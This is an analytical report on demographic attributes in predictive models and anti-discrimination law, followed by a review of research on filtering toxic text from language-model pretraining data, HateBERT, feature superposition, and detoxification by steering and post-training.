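*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that demographic data is commonly missing, because privacy law often restricts its collection and many people decline to answer. Methods that don't need the attribute measure something other than fairness between groups. One approach improves results for whichever people the model serves worst, who may be unusual cases with no group in common. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) notes that discarding demographic data makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse.

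An organisation can withhold the attribute from the model and still use it to audit the finished decisions by group. A lender could even leave the data with an outside auditor.

In *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, Purdy and Glass (2020) describe a model they built for Oregon's child welfare agency. It predicts whether a child who goes back to their parents will be in care again within a year, as happened in 17% of past cases. Because the agency recorded race and ethnicity, Purdy and Glass could check how often the model wrongly predicted success or failure for each of four groups. They judged the uncorrected model clearly unfair and set a separate cut-off for each group to bring the error rates closer together. According to them, other American child welfare agencies either ignored the fairness of such tools or audited them without correcting anything.

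### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The case for aware models depends on their learning to predict the right outcome. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data show who was arrested. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, an aware model will learn that group membership predicts arrest and give members of that group higher risk scores. This makes the model more accurate at predicting arrests, but it also reproduces the bias in policing.

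Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, work out when a developer should leave a feature out for this reason. Call the true outcome Y, the recorded outcome Y′, the feature in question Z and the other features X. For a model in which Z has a linear effect, leaving Z out improves predictions of Y if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

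Among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is associated with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse.

Using an attribute can easily make decisions less fair when a model predicts a biased measure, such as arrests instead of offences. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one district and a quarter in another, and people in both commit eight offences a year on average. Two men, one from each district, were each arrested three times last year. The first probably committed about six offences and the second about twelve. People with unusual years tend to move back towards the average, so suppose each moves halfway. The first man will then commit seven offences next year and the second ten, but police will arrest the first 3.5 times on average and the second 2.5 times. A model that knows the district and predicts arrests will therefore rank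 the wrong man as more dangerous. Without the district, it would rate them equally, which is still inaccurate but less harmful.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in health care. Some American hospitals choose patients for extra care with models that predict future medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need. White patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to care. The researchers trained one model on 150 features and another on 128 of them, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. For every size of programme they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases a year later, and more Black patients.

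This is good evidence that leaving features out can make decisions both fairer and more accurate. It is weaker evidence for blindness to race, because the smaller model also lacked past costs, which were probably the main source of the problem. The data were also a synthetic copy of real patient records, made to protect privacy. If errors in the recorded outcome are random and unrelated to the features, the usual advice holds and more information improves predictions. In most applications nobody observes the true outcome, so the developer has to judge whether the errors are related to the features partly from knowledge of how police or hospitals work.

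### Screens and anonymous CVs

The best-known successes of blindness involve human judges. Starting in the 1970s, many American orchestras auditioned musicians behind a screen. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000) used audition records to compare how the same musicians did with and without a screen. They estimated that a screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by about half, and concluded that screens had helped more women win places.

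Goldin and Rouse's results are compatible with a large benefit from screens but don't establish one. In the raw figures, women did worse behind screens than in open auditions. Goldin and Rouse's explanation was that blind auditions may have attracted more women who were less likely to succeed. Their main result therefore depends on the much smaller number of musicians who auditioned both ways. The screen appeared to hurt women in semi-final rounds, and many of the estimates had large margins of error, as the paper acknowledged. In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the data were too noisy to support the figures people usually quote.

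Even so, concealing a player's sex ought to work in an orchestra audition. If jurors are prejudiced, they are reacting to seeing a woman, and a screen prevents them from seeing her. The music reveals little about the player's sex, and orchestras have used carpets to muffle the sound of shoes. Jurors also hear the playing they are supposed to judge, so they don't have to infer ability from a record that might mean different things for men and women.

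Job applications are harder to make blind. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015), evaluated a French programme in which the public employment service randomly assigned firms to receive CVs with or without names. Firms that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One reason was that firms had volunteered for the trial, and those that did may already have been well disposed towards minorities. Employers who knew a candidate belonged to a minority also seemed to hold weak points in the CV against them less. A gap in employment may be weaker evidence about the ability of someone who faces discrimination, and an employer who doesn't know who the applicant is cannot allow for that. This is the same problem as with family history in the cancer data, except that a person is making the judgement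 instead of a model.

Other trials had different results. In Gothenburg, Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans (2012) found that anonymous applications helped women and people of non-Western origin get interviews, but only the women got more job offers. An Australian government trial in 2017 asked more than 2,000 public servants to shortlist invented candidates. The public servants slightly favoured women and minority candidates when the applications identified them, and anonymity removed that advantage.

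Concealing an attribute such as sex helps a group when the people deciding would otherwise discriminate against it, but removes an advantage when they would have favoured it. Concealment is therefore useful to an employer who suspects its recruiters are prejudiced, though the employer would have to compare its past decisions by group to find out. It works less well for scoring models. A model has no prejudice of its own, but when its training data contain other people's prejudice, it can often still reproduce that prejudice after the column recording the attribute is deleted.

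### Whether accuracy is enough

Someone can accept all of this evidence and still object to group-based scores. An aware model gives a man and a woman with the same record different scores because of their sex, which he can't change. Men with his record may reoffend more often on average than women with the same record, but he may not be like most men. Khor and colleagues describe a related concern in medicine, where critics fear that using race as a predictor will make a social category look like a biological one.

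Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that sex-specific scores could reduce trust in the courts, and that the legal and social benefits of blindness may sometimes outweigh its drawbacks. But they reply that blind scores also hold people to different standards, as when women are jailed at a lower risk than men. The disagreement is partly about what equal treatment means. Defenders of blindness want people with the same record to get the same decision, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues want this for people with the same risk. No rule can satisfy both when the same record indicates different levels of risk in different groups.

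It also matters who gains from the correction. In the cancer study by Zink and colleagues, the blind model gave Black patients scores that were too low, and a higher score brings screening that could save a patient's life. In lending, a higher risk estimate means a refusal or a more expensive loan. In the earlier two-district example, a lender that used group membership would give every member of group B a default risk of 20%, which is higher than the blind model's estimate for any of them. That may be accurate, but if past discrimination caused the difference, the lender would be charging the victims of that discrimination for its effects. The accuracy case for using race is therefore much clearer in cancer screening than in credit scoring.

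### The law in late 2026

American law mostly forbids organisations to use protected attributes in individual decisions, a practice lawyers call disparate treatment. Government bodies need a very strong justification to classify people by race, and a somewhat weaker one to classify them by sex. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred colleges from considering an applicant's race as such, although they may consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. A college therefore could not lawfully use the race-aware model that Kleinberg and colleagues tested. Since 1991, employment law has also prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out the kind of correction that Oregon made from being used in hiring. Kim argues that the law still allows developers to consider race when they check a model for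 bias and repair it.

The other main doctrine, disparate impact, resembles the effects test that the credit rules contained until 2026. An organisation can defend a practice by showing a good reason for it. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company's high-school diploma requirement kept Black workers from promotion and had little to do with the job. The federal government has recently withdrawn much of its support for such claims. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give them low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The CFPB's removal of the effects test was part of the same shift. Workers can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and some states have broader laws. But American companies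 now have less reason to fear a federal investigation of their disparities, which weakens their incentive to collect the data that would reveal them.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. This made it hard for developers to check their systems for racial bias. The AI Act of 2024 created an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

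In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They would extend the permission to process sensitive personal data for bias detection to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a summary published by the Council of the EU. The EU's data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary and within a clearly limited scope, the National Law Review reported. Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*, and the amendments took effect in July.

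The final text puts the permission in a new Article 4a, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as a legal basis for using sensitive data "on an exceptional basis" to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the wider legal basis among the main changes. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the campaign group EDRi, objects that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards for such data. The amendments also postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so many developers are allowed to look for bias before the Act requires it.

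Article 4a lets a European lender use ethnic origin to check and correct its credit model, but gives it no general right to score applicants by ethnicity. EU law has required insurers to charge men and women the same since December 2012, after the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that allowed different prices when sound statistics supported them.

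## Recognising toxic language after it has been filtered out

Deleting abusive pages from a language model's training data leaves it little from which to learn how people use slurs. The model may then write less abuse, as the developer wanted, but it may also become worse at detecting abuse in other people's text. Deleting the race column from a lender's data removes less information, because the lender's model can usually still infer race from the other columns.

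### An experiment with 28 models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 language models, changing one thing about the training data each time. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. The data came from C4, a public collection of web pages from 2019, and the Pile, a public corpus that combines 22 sources such as books, scientific papers, court opinions and computer code.

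The researchers filtered for toxicity by scoring the documents with Perspective and removing those above a cut-off. They tried five cut-offs, from 0.95, which kept 98% of C4, down to 0.3, which kept 61%. They also tried the word list that C4's creators had originally used, starting from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with it. Every model trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so filtering changed the text a model trained on but not the amount.

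They then tested toxicity identification. They fine-tuned each model separately on three sets of labelled texts and tested it on new texts from the same set:

- Social Bias Frames contains posts that imply biases and offensive stereotypes.
- ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them subtle.
- DynaHate contains posts that people wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier, over four rounds. The researchers tested on the last two.

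The score was the AUC, multiplied by 100, so a model that ranked every toxic text above every harmless one would score 100.

To test toxic generation, the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and had the models continue prompts. Some prompts came from the test by Gehman and colleagues, and others mentioned a gender, race or religion. The researchers used Perspective to score the continuations for toxicity.

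### What the filters cost

The table gives the results for C4. The last two columns show the average percentage change from the unfiltered model across all the tests of each kind.

| Removed from C4 | Share kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | | |
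| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% | −25.6% |
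| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it, though only slightly at most cut-offs. Removing everything above 0.5 reduced toxic generation by about a third and identification by less than 2%, a trade-off that many developers would accept.

The strictest filter caused a larger drop, from 84.2 to 75.6 in the last round of DynaHate. Out of 1,000 pairs of one hateful and one harmless post, the unfiltered model would rank about 158 the wrong way round and the filtered model about 244. On ToxiGen, the filtered model lost less than a point, possibly because a filter that mainly catches explicit language removes less of what a model needs to recognise subtle insults.

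The steep fall on DynaHate occurred in only one model. For the model trained on the Pile, the strictest filter kept a similar share of the data (60%), but the score on the same round fell only from 84.1 to 81.3. The average identification score fell by 2.7%, and toxic generation fell by 31.1%. A loss of about 3% to 5% is therefore a fairer summary of the effect of very strict filtering on identification than the 10% drop on that one test.

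Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, because pretraining is expensive, so chance could explain some of these differences. Their results include two sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4. Its two scores on Social Bias Frames are 91.2 and 93.1, a bigger gap than most of the filters produced, but its averages over the four tests are 88.9 and 88.8.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. All twelve models with an ordinary toxicity filter scored lower on average at identifying toxic language than the unfiltered model. On both corpora, the average score also fell with each stricter cut-off. If the differences were only noise, the six models trained on each corpus would appear in exactly that order about once in 720 tries.

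### Removing the least toxic text

The last row of the C4 table shows an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents instead of the most toxic. The model trained on the remaining data had the best identification score on every test, and it also generated the most toxic text. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters to developers who want a model to do well on tasks involving toxic material, such as content moderation.

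Their evidence for this is thinner than their evidence that ordinary filters do harm. They trained only one model with an inverse filter, and it led on ToxiGen by only 0.3 points. On Social Bias Frames it scored 93.2, almost the same as the higher of the two scores for unfiltered C4. The filter also changed the mix of documents very little. Removing the mildest 8% of C4 raised the share of documents scoring above 0.5 only from 24% to 26%.

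The model also improved at tasks unrelated to abuse. It did 1.7% better than the unfiltered model on average across 27 sets of questions on subjects such as science, common sense and the contents of Wikipedia. The strictest ordinary filter lowered the same average by 2.7%, with the largest loss (4.4%) on questions drawn from the web. Removing the mildest pages probably helped here because some of them were poor training material, such as boilerplate. Part of the gain in toxicity identification may have the same cause.

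Longpre and colleagues conclude from the trade-off that developers should use pretraining to make the model good at recognising toxicity, since they have other ways to reduce toxic generation afterwards. This is sensible if those later methods work reliably. *Deep Ignorance* found filtering effective against biological knowledge, but it also treats toxicity as a case where filtering does not seem to give lasting protection.

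### Quality filters increased both abilities

Developers also filter for quality, usually with a classifier that favours text resembling reference material such as books and Wikipedia. Longpre and colleagues looked at 17 well-known models and listed a quality filter for every one but a toxicity filter for only four. They then tested the quality filter Google had used for its GLaM and PaLM models.

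Models trained on the filtered data were generally better at identifying toxic text and generated 7% to 11% more of it, although one might expect such a filter to remove abuse along with spam. The strictest version of the filter discarded more than half of C4 and still raised the average identification score by 1.8%.

Part of the explanation is that well-written text can be toxic. Books had some of the highest quality scores in the Pile, but their average toxicity score was 3.5 times that of the whole corpus, because novels contain swearing, violence and sex. A filter that favours bookish prose therefore keeps a lot of strong language. But an inverse quality filter, which removed the best-written pages, also raised toxic generation by about 10%, and Longpre and colleagues say the quality score alone does not explain it.

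A developer who filters for quality may therefore increase toxic generation unintentionally. The result is also relevant to the objection that the filtered models in the toxicity experiments did worse only because they had less data.

### Whether the missing data explain the loss

Longpre and colleagues raise this objection themselves about question answering. Their other experiments, in which they trained models on the Pile with one kind of source left out, help address it for identifying toxic language.

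| Removed | Share of the corpus | Change in identification |
|---|---|---|
| Pile: toxicity above 0.9 | 3% | −0.9% |
| Pile: toxicity above 0.5 | 19% | −1.6% |
| Pile: code and mathematics | 19% | +0.2% |
| Pile: biomedical papers | 15% | −0.2% |
| Pile: academic papers | 13% | 0.0% |
| Pile: books | 7% | −1.3% |
| Pile: pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.5% |
| C4: low-quality pages | 54% | +1.8% |

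The type of content removed from the Pile clearly affected the models' ability to identify toxic language more than the amount did. Removing code and mathematics shrank the dataset by as much as removing everything with a toxicity score above 0.5, but only the toxicity filter made the models worse at this task. Removing the 3% of documents with the highest toxicity scores did more damage than removing all the biomedical papers.

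But the missing toxicity may not have caused the loss. Code contains few sentences like those in the tests, so a model can do well on them without it. Books and web pages contain more toxic text than most of the Pile, but they also contain more dialogue, argument and everyday speech, which could help a model classify social media posts. Removing books also lowered average performance on the question-answering tests by 2.7%.

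A better control would remove the same number of ordinary web pages at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a similar test with small models and a small corpus, in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the models' measured bias considerably and made their general performance slightly worse. Removing as many harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. The performance loss therefore came from having less data, while the larger drop in bias came from removing toxic text. This suggests that the lower question-answering scores in the larger study may also be due to lost data. But the BabyLM experiment measured bias rather than recognition of toxic language, so it cannot show whether any loss of that ability comes from having less data or from removing toxic text.

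### What Perspective counts as toxic

The results also depend on how the classifier defines toxicity. Perspective scored 24% of C4 above 0.5. When Meta checked the training data for its Llama 2 models with a different classifier, about 0.2% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher. The two corpora differ, and Meta averaged the scores of each document's lines, so one insult on a long page had little effect on its score. Even so, a difference of more than a hundredfold must come largely from the classifiers.

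The strictest filter in the C4 experiment removed 39% of the corpus, and most people would probably call only a small part of that toxic. The removed text would have included frank but harmless writing, some of it by or about minorities. Documents that Perspective scored as highly toxic were also about 2.5 times as long as the average C4 document, so one passage may have been enough to get a long document removed. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing text that Perspective scores as toxic. A filter that removed only real abuse might do less damage, or more damage per page removed.

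Perspective also scored the models' output. A model trained without high-scoring text will tend to write low-scoring text, so the measured fall in toxic generation may be larger than human readers would find. This problem affects the identification tests less, because their labels did not come from Perspective.

As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running but is about to close. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the tool, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will keep Perspective active until 31 December and will not help users move to a replacement. Researchers have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but nobody will be able to score new text with it after that date, so the C4 experiment will be impossible to repeat exactly. It was already hard to repeat because Perspective could change without notice. When their study appeared at a conference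 in 2024, Longpre and colleagues added that they could not release the trained models or their code.

### Small models and direct teaching

The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models to judge whether a post was toxic. Each round of fine-tuning had 10,000 steps of 128 examples, so a model went through the labelled posts several times. The filtered models still did worse than unfiltered ones, probably because a model learns what words mean and how to represent toxicity internally mostly during pretraining. This matters because a developer who has filtered the pretraining data would have to use later training to repair the damage.

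The same study found that other gaps in pretraining can persist after fine-tuning. Models did worse on news articles and tweets when their pretraining data came from different years, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same years as the articles and tweets. The effect was larger in 1.5-billion-parameter models than in 20-million-parameter ones, so larger models are not necessarily better at making up for such gaps.

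Current models, however, are far larger than either and train on much more text. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, trained on about 80 times as many tokens as these models. No filter catches everything, and in a corpus of that size the abuse it misses could still be a great deal of text. A large model might learn all it needs from that text, in which case moderate filtering would do it little harm.

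A moderator can also ask today's chatbots whether a comment breaks the rules without fine-tuning them first. Longpre and colleagues did not test this use, though they suspect the results would be similar. A filtered model might do even worse without thousands of labelled examples to learn from, but commercial chatbots go through much more varied post-training than the models in the study did. The 2023 results are good evidence that filtering can weaken recognition, but a poor guide to how much it would weaken a leading model in 2026.

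### Training on abuse

If training on less abusive language makes a model worse at recognising it, training on more should help. *HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021) tested this with BERT, a 2018 Google model trained on books and Wikipedia. The researchers trained BERT further to fill in missing words in about 1.5 million unlabelled messages from communities that Reddit had banned for abusive or hateful content. Only about 17% of the messages contained a word from the researchers' list of offensive terms, so a word list would have missed most of this material.

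They then fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT in the same way on three sets of labelled tweets. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are flagged correctly with the share of relevant tweets the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| What the model had to find | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| Abusive language | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Hate speech against migrants and women | 0.480 | 0.516 |

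HateBERT did better on all three, although the first difference is within the normal variation between runs. The extra training also changed how the model completed sentences. For "Women are", BERT's top suggestions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults to women's intelligence. As in the filtering experiments, better recognition came with more toxic output.

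The advantage did not always carry over to new material. When Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the hate-speech tweets and tested them on the other two sets, HateBERT did worse than BERT.

*Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (Masud, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives more reason for doubt. It compared several such models on seven data sets, keeping each model fixed and training only a small classifier on top. With a more complex classifier, plain BERT performed about as well as HateBERT and sometimes better. BERTweet also beat HateBERT, although the 850 million tweets it learned from were not chosen for being abusive.

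This points to a confound in the HateBERT experiment. The model learned about abuse from the Reddit messages, but it also learned about short, informal posts, which were rare in the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was trained on. Either could have helped it with tweets. Separating the two effects would require training another copy of BERT on the same number of messages from ordinary Reddit communities. Tweets contain plenty of insults too, so BERTweet's success suggests that a model can get enough exposure to abuse from ordinary online conversation, not that such exposure is useless.

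Masud and colleagues also found that results of this kind are unstable. On the tweets labelled for offensive language, F1 ranged from 0.647 to 0.731 depending only on the random starting values. This spread is more than twice HateBERT's largest gain. However, Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model and averaged five runs, which gave much steadier scores. Overall, HateBERT weakly supports the idea that exposure improves recognition, and the filtering experiments support it more strongly.

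### What developers do

Meta excluded some websites with a lot of personal information from the pretraining data for its Llama 2 models, but according to *Llama 2* (2023) it did no further filtering, for three reasons. The models would be more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech. Heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. And a model that has seen toxic text needs fewer examples in later safety training. Meta cites earlier research for this last point and reports that it observed the same thing.

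Meta also acknowledged that, before safety training, the Llama 2 models gave toxic continuations to between 21% and 26% of prompts in a test based on ToxiGen, no better than comparable models. The smallest Falcon model, from another developer, did so for only 15%. Meta suggested that its light filtering might explain the Llama 2 results, and warned developers not to deploy the models without substantial safety training. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, interprets Meta's approach as leaving toxic generation to be dealt with at a later stage of training.

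Developers of some newer models, including Apertus in 2025 and Beam in 2026, have filtered more than Meta did. The evidence from C4 suggests that a filter that removes 5% of documents, as Apertus's did, would reduce identification of toxic language by about 1%, though the two cases involve different classifiers, languages and models.

Much less is public about the most widely used commercial models. *Dolma* reports that "next to nothing" is known about the pretraining data of Claude, one of the models for which Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filter. Claude's developer may share Meta's view, or may filter toxic text without saying so.

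## How exposure shapes a model's internal concept of toxicity

Longpre and colleagues measured how well filtered models recognised toxic text, but did not examine the models' internal representations to find out why recognition got worse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that has read very little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, and that more exposure separates them. The extra exposure makes the model write more abuse at first, but this separation also makes abuse easier to suppress later, so developers may end up with a less toxic model than if they had filtered the training data.

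### More concepts than dimensions

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, activations that lie far along one direction might mean that the text is in French. Researchers who study the insides of models call such a concept a feature. Here the word does not mean a column in a lender's table.

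A developer could read or change each feature separately if every feature's direction were at right angles to all the others. But a space with M dimensions has room for only M such directions, and a language model needs to represent many more concepts than that.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. This overlapping storage, called superposition, causes interference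 because an active feature also registers faintly as its neighbours, but that matters little if the features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) has since reported strong superposition in large language models.

### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

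Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of feature i, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The absolute value is needed because opposite directions also interfere, as moving along one means moving back along the other.

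When a model has limited space for its features, it can separate one feature only by moving others closer together. For example, if a model stores three features in a plane with their lines 60° apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If one line is moved to 80° from both of the others, its entanglement falls to 0.17, but the other two are then 20° apart and have an entanglement of 0.94.

Some overlap is unavoidable. For N directions in M dimensions, the squared cosines of all ordered pairs add up to at least N²/M − N. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, so the average squared cosine is at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M). The worst pair can't be better than the average, which gives

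max Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, the squares add up to at least 24 over 132 pairs, so the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Twelve directions cannot reach it, because at most six lines in four dimensions can all be at equal angles. A regular arrangement achieves 0.5.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with these dimensions. The training data came from three artificial sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences of symbols, and each sequence counted as a feature. One source supplied less data than the other two. The researchers varied how much less and trained ten networks at each setting. Features from the two well-represented sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above the minimum. Features from the rare source were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward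 the same level as the source's share of the data grew.

This supports the idea that a rare feature overlaps most, but the toy network has unusually few dimensions for its features. Li and colleagues give a size of 1,024 dimensions for the language model they trained next. At that size, the bound is only about 0.03 even with a million features, so a lack of space would not force the model to mix toxicity with other concepts. The mechanism requires that training separates rare concepts poorly even when there is room.

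Overlap also depends on which features occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that in a small network trained on word data, the 522 most frequent words shared directions in a way that used their correlations, while 4,073 others did not. So even frequent features can overlap. If the abuse in a corpus nearly always comes in short, slangy posts, adding more of those posts may not help a model distinguish abuse from slang.

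### Adding 4chan to a cleaner corpus

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, which they treated as clean, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, in steps of 5% up to 25% of the data. They trained two models at each setting, with total training data ranging from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of C4 was constant, no model did worse merely from training on less ordinary text.

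In the toxicity identification test, each model saw four worked examples and then had to answer yes or no to whether a statement from ToxiGen was toxic. Models trained on a larger share of 4chan data did steadily better. This result fills a gap left by the filtering experiments, in which the models were fine-tuned for thousands of steps before the test.

The extra toxic text had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% 4chan data and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so none of the models was far above chance.

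The researchers then looked for the concept inside the models with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to separate two kinds of text using only a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the concept corresponds at least roughly to a direction in those activations. Li and colleagues fitted one probe to each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, using 8,960 human-rated ToxiGen texts. They compared the model without 4chan to the one with 25%. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the second model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the second model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matter most for steering.

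Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic for the model trained on C4 alone and about 11, including "stupid", for the model also trained on 4chan. The second list also contained "Jew" and "Jews", so that model's direction probably captures some of the groups 4chan users attack as well as what makes their posts abusive.

Li and colleagues conclude that toxic data made the concept less entangled, but their evidence in OLMo is indirect. Measuring entanglement requires knowing the directions of all the other features, which was possible only in the toy network. A probe measures how well a model separates toxic text from harmless text, not how far the toxicity direction overlaps with others, such as the direction for informal grammar.

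### Steering away from toxicity

Steering means shifting a model's activations while it writes. In the version Li and colleagues used, called inference-time intervention, the developer picks the heads that represent toxicity most accurately, here 30 of them, and moves their activations away from the toxic direction at each token. In simplified form,

a′ = a − αv

where a is a head's activations, v is the toxicity direction and α is the strength. The researchers used strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

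Entanglement matters because the shift also moves the model along every feature that overlaps with v. If another feature has a cosine of 0.8 with the toxicity direction, a shift of 8 moves the model 6.4 units along that feature, compared with only 0.8 units if the cosine is 0.1. A developer whose toxicity direction overlaps less with other features can therefore apply a larger shift before the writing gets worse.

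The table compares the model trained without 4chan data to the one trained with 10% 4chan data. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a test by Gehman and colleagues that uses sentences from the web. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic. Language loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

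| Steering | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model on both tests, but with weak steering it was less toxic. On ToxiGen, weak steering cut its score by 33 points and the other model's by only 5. The two models had almost the same language-modeling loss.

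Stronger steering raises the model's loss. A loss of 2.62 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.23 raises that to about 25 tokens. Some of the very low toxicity under strong steering may therefore come from text that no longer makes much sense, which Perspective is unlikely to rate as toxic.

It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss than at the same steering strength. The 4chan model's loss under medium steering (2.85) is close to the other model's under strong steering (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). One possible reason is that the researchers fitted their probes to ToxiGen texts. If they took the steering directions from the same probes, steering would work best on similar prompts.

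Telling the models to be respectful and avoid toxic content had a similar effect. The toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts hardly changed for the model trained without 4chan data (31.2 to 31.0) but dropped from 46.1 to 24.8 for the model trained with it. On ToxiGen, the two models ended up with close scores, at 32.1 and 29.1.

### Ordinary post-training

Most developers rely on post-training more than on steering, so Li and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair.

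| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

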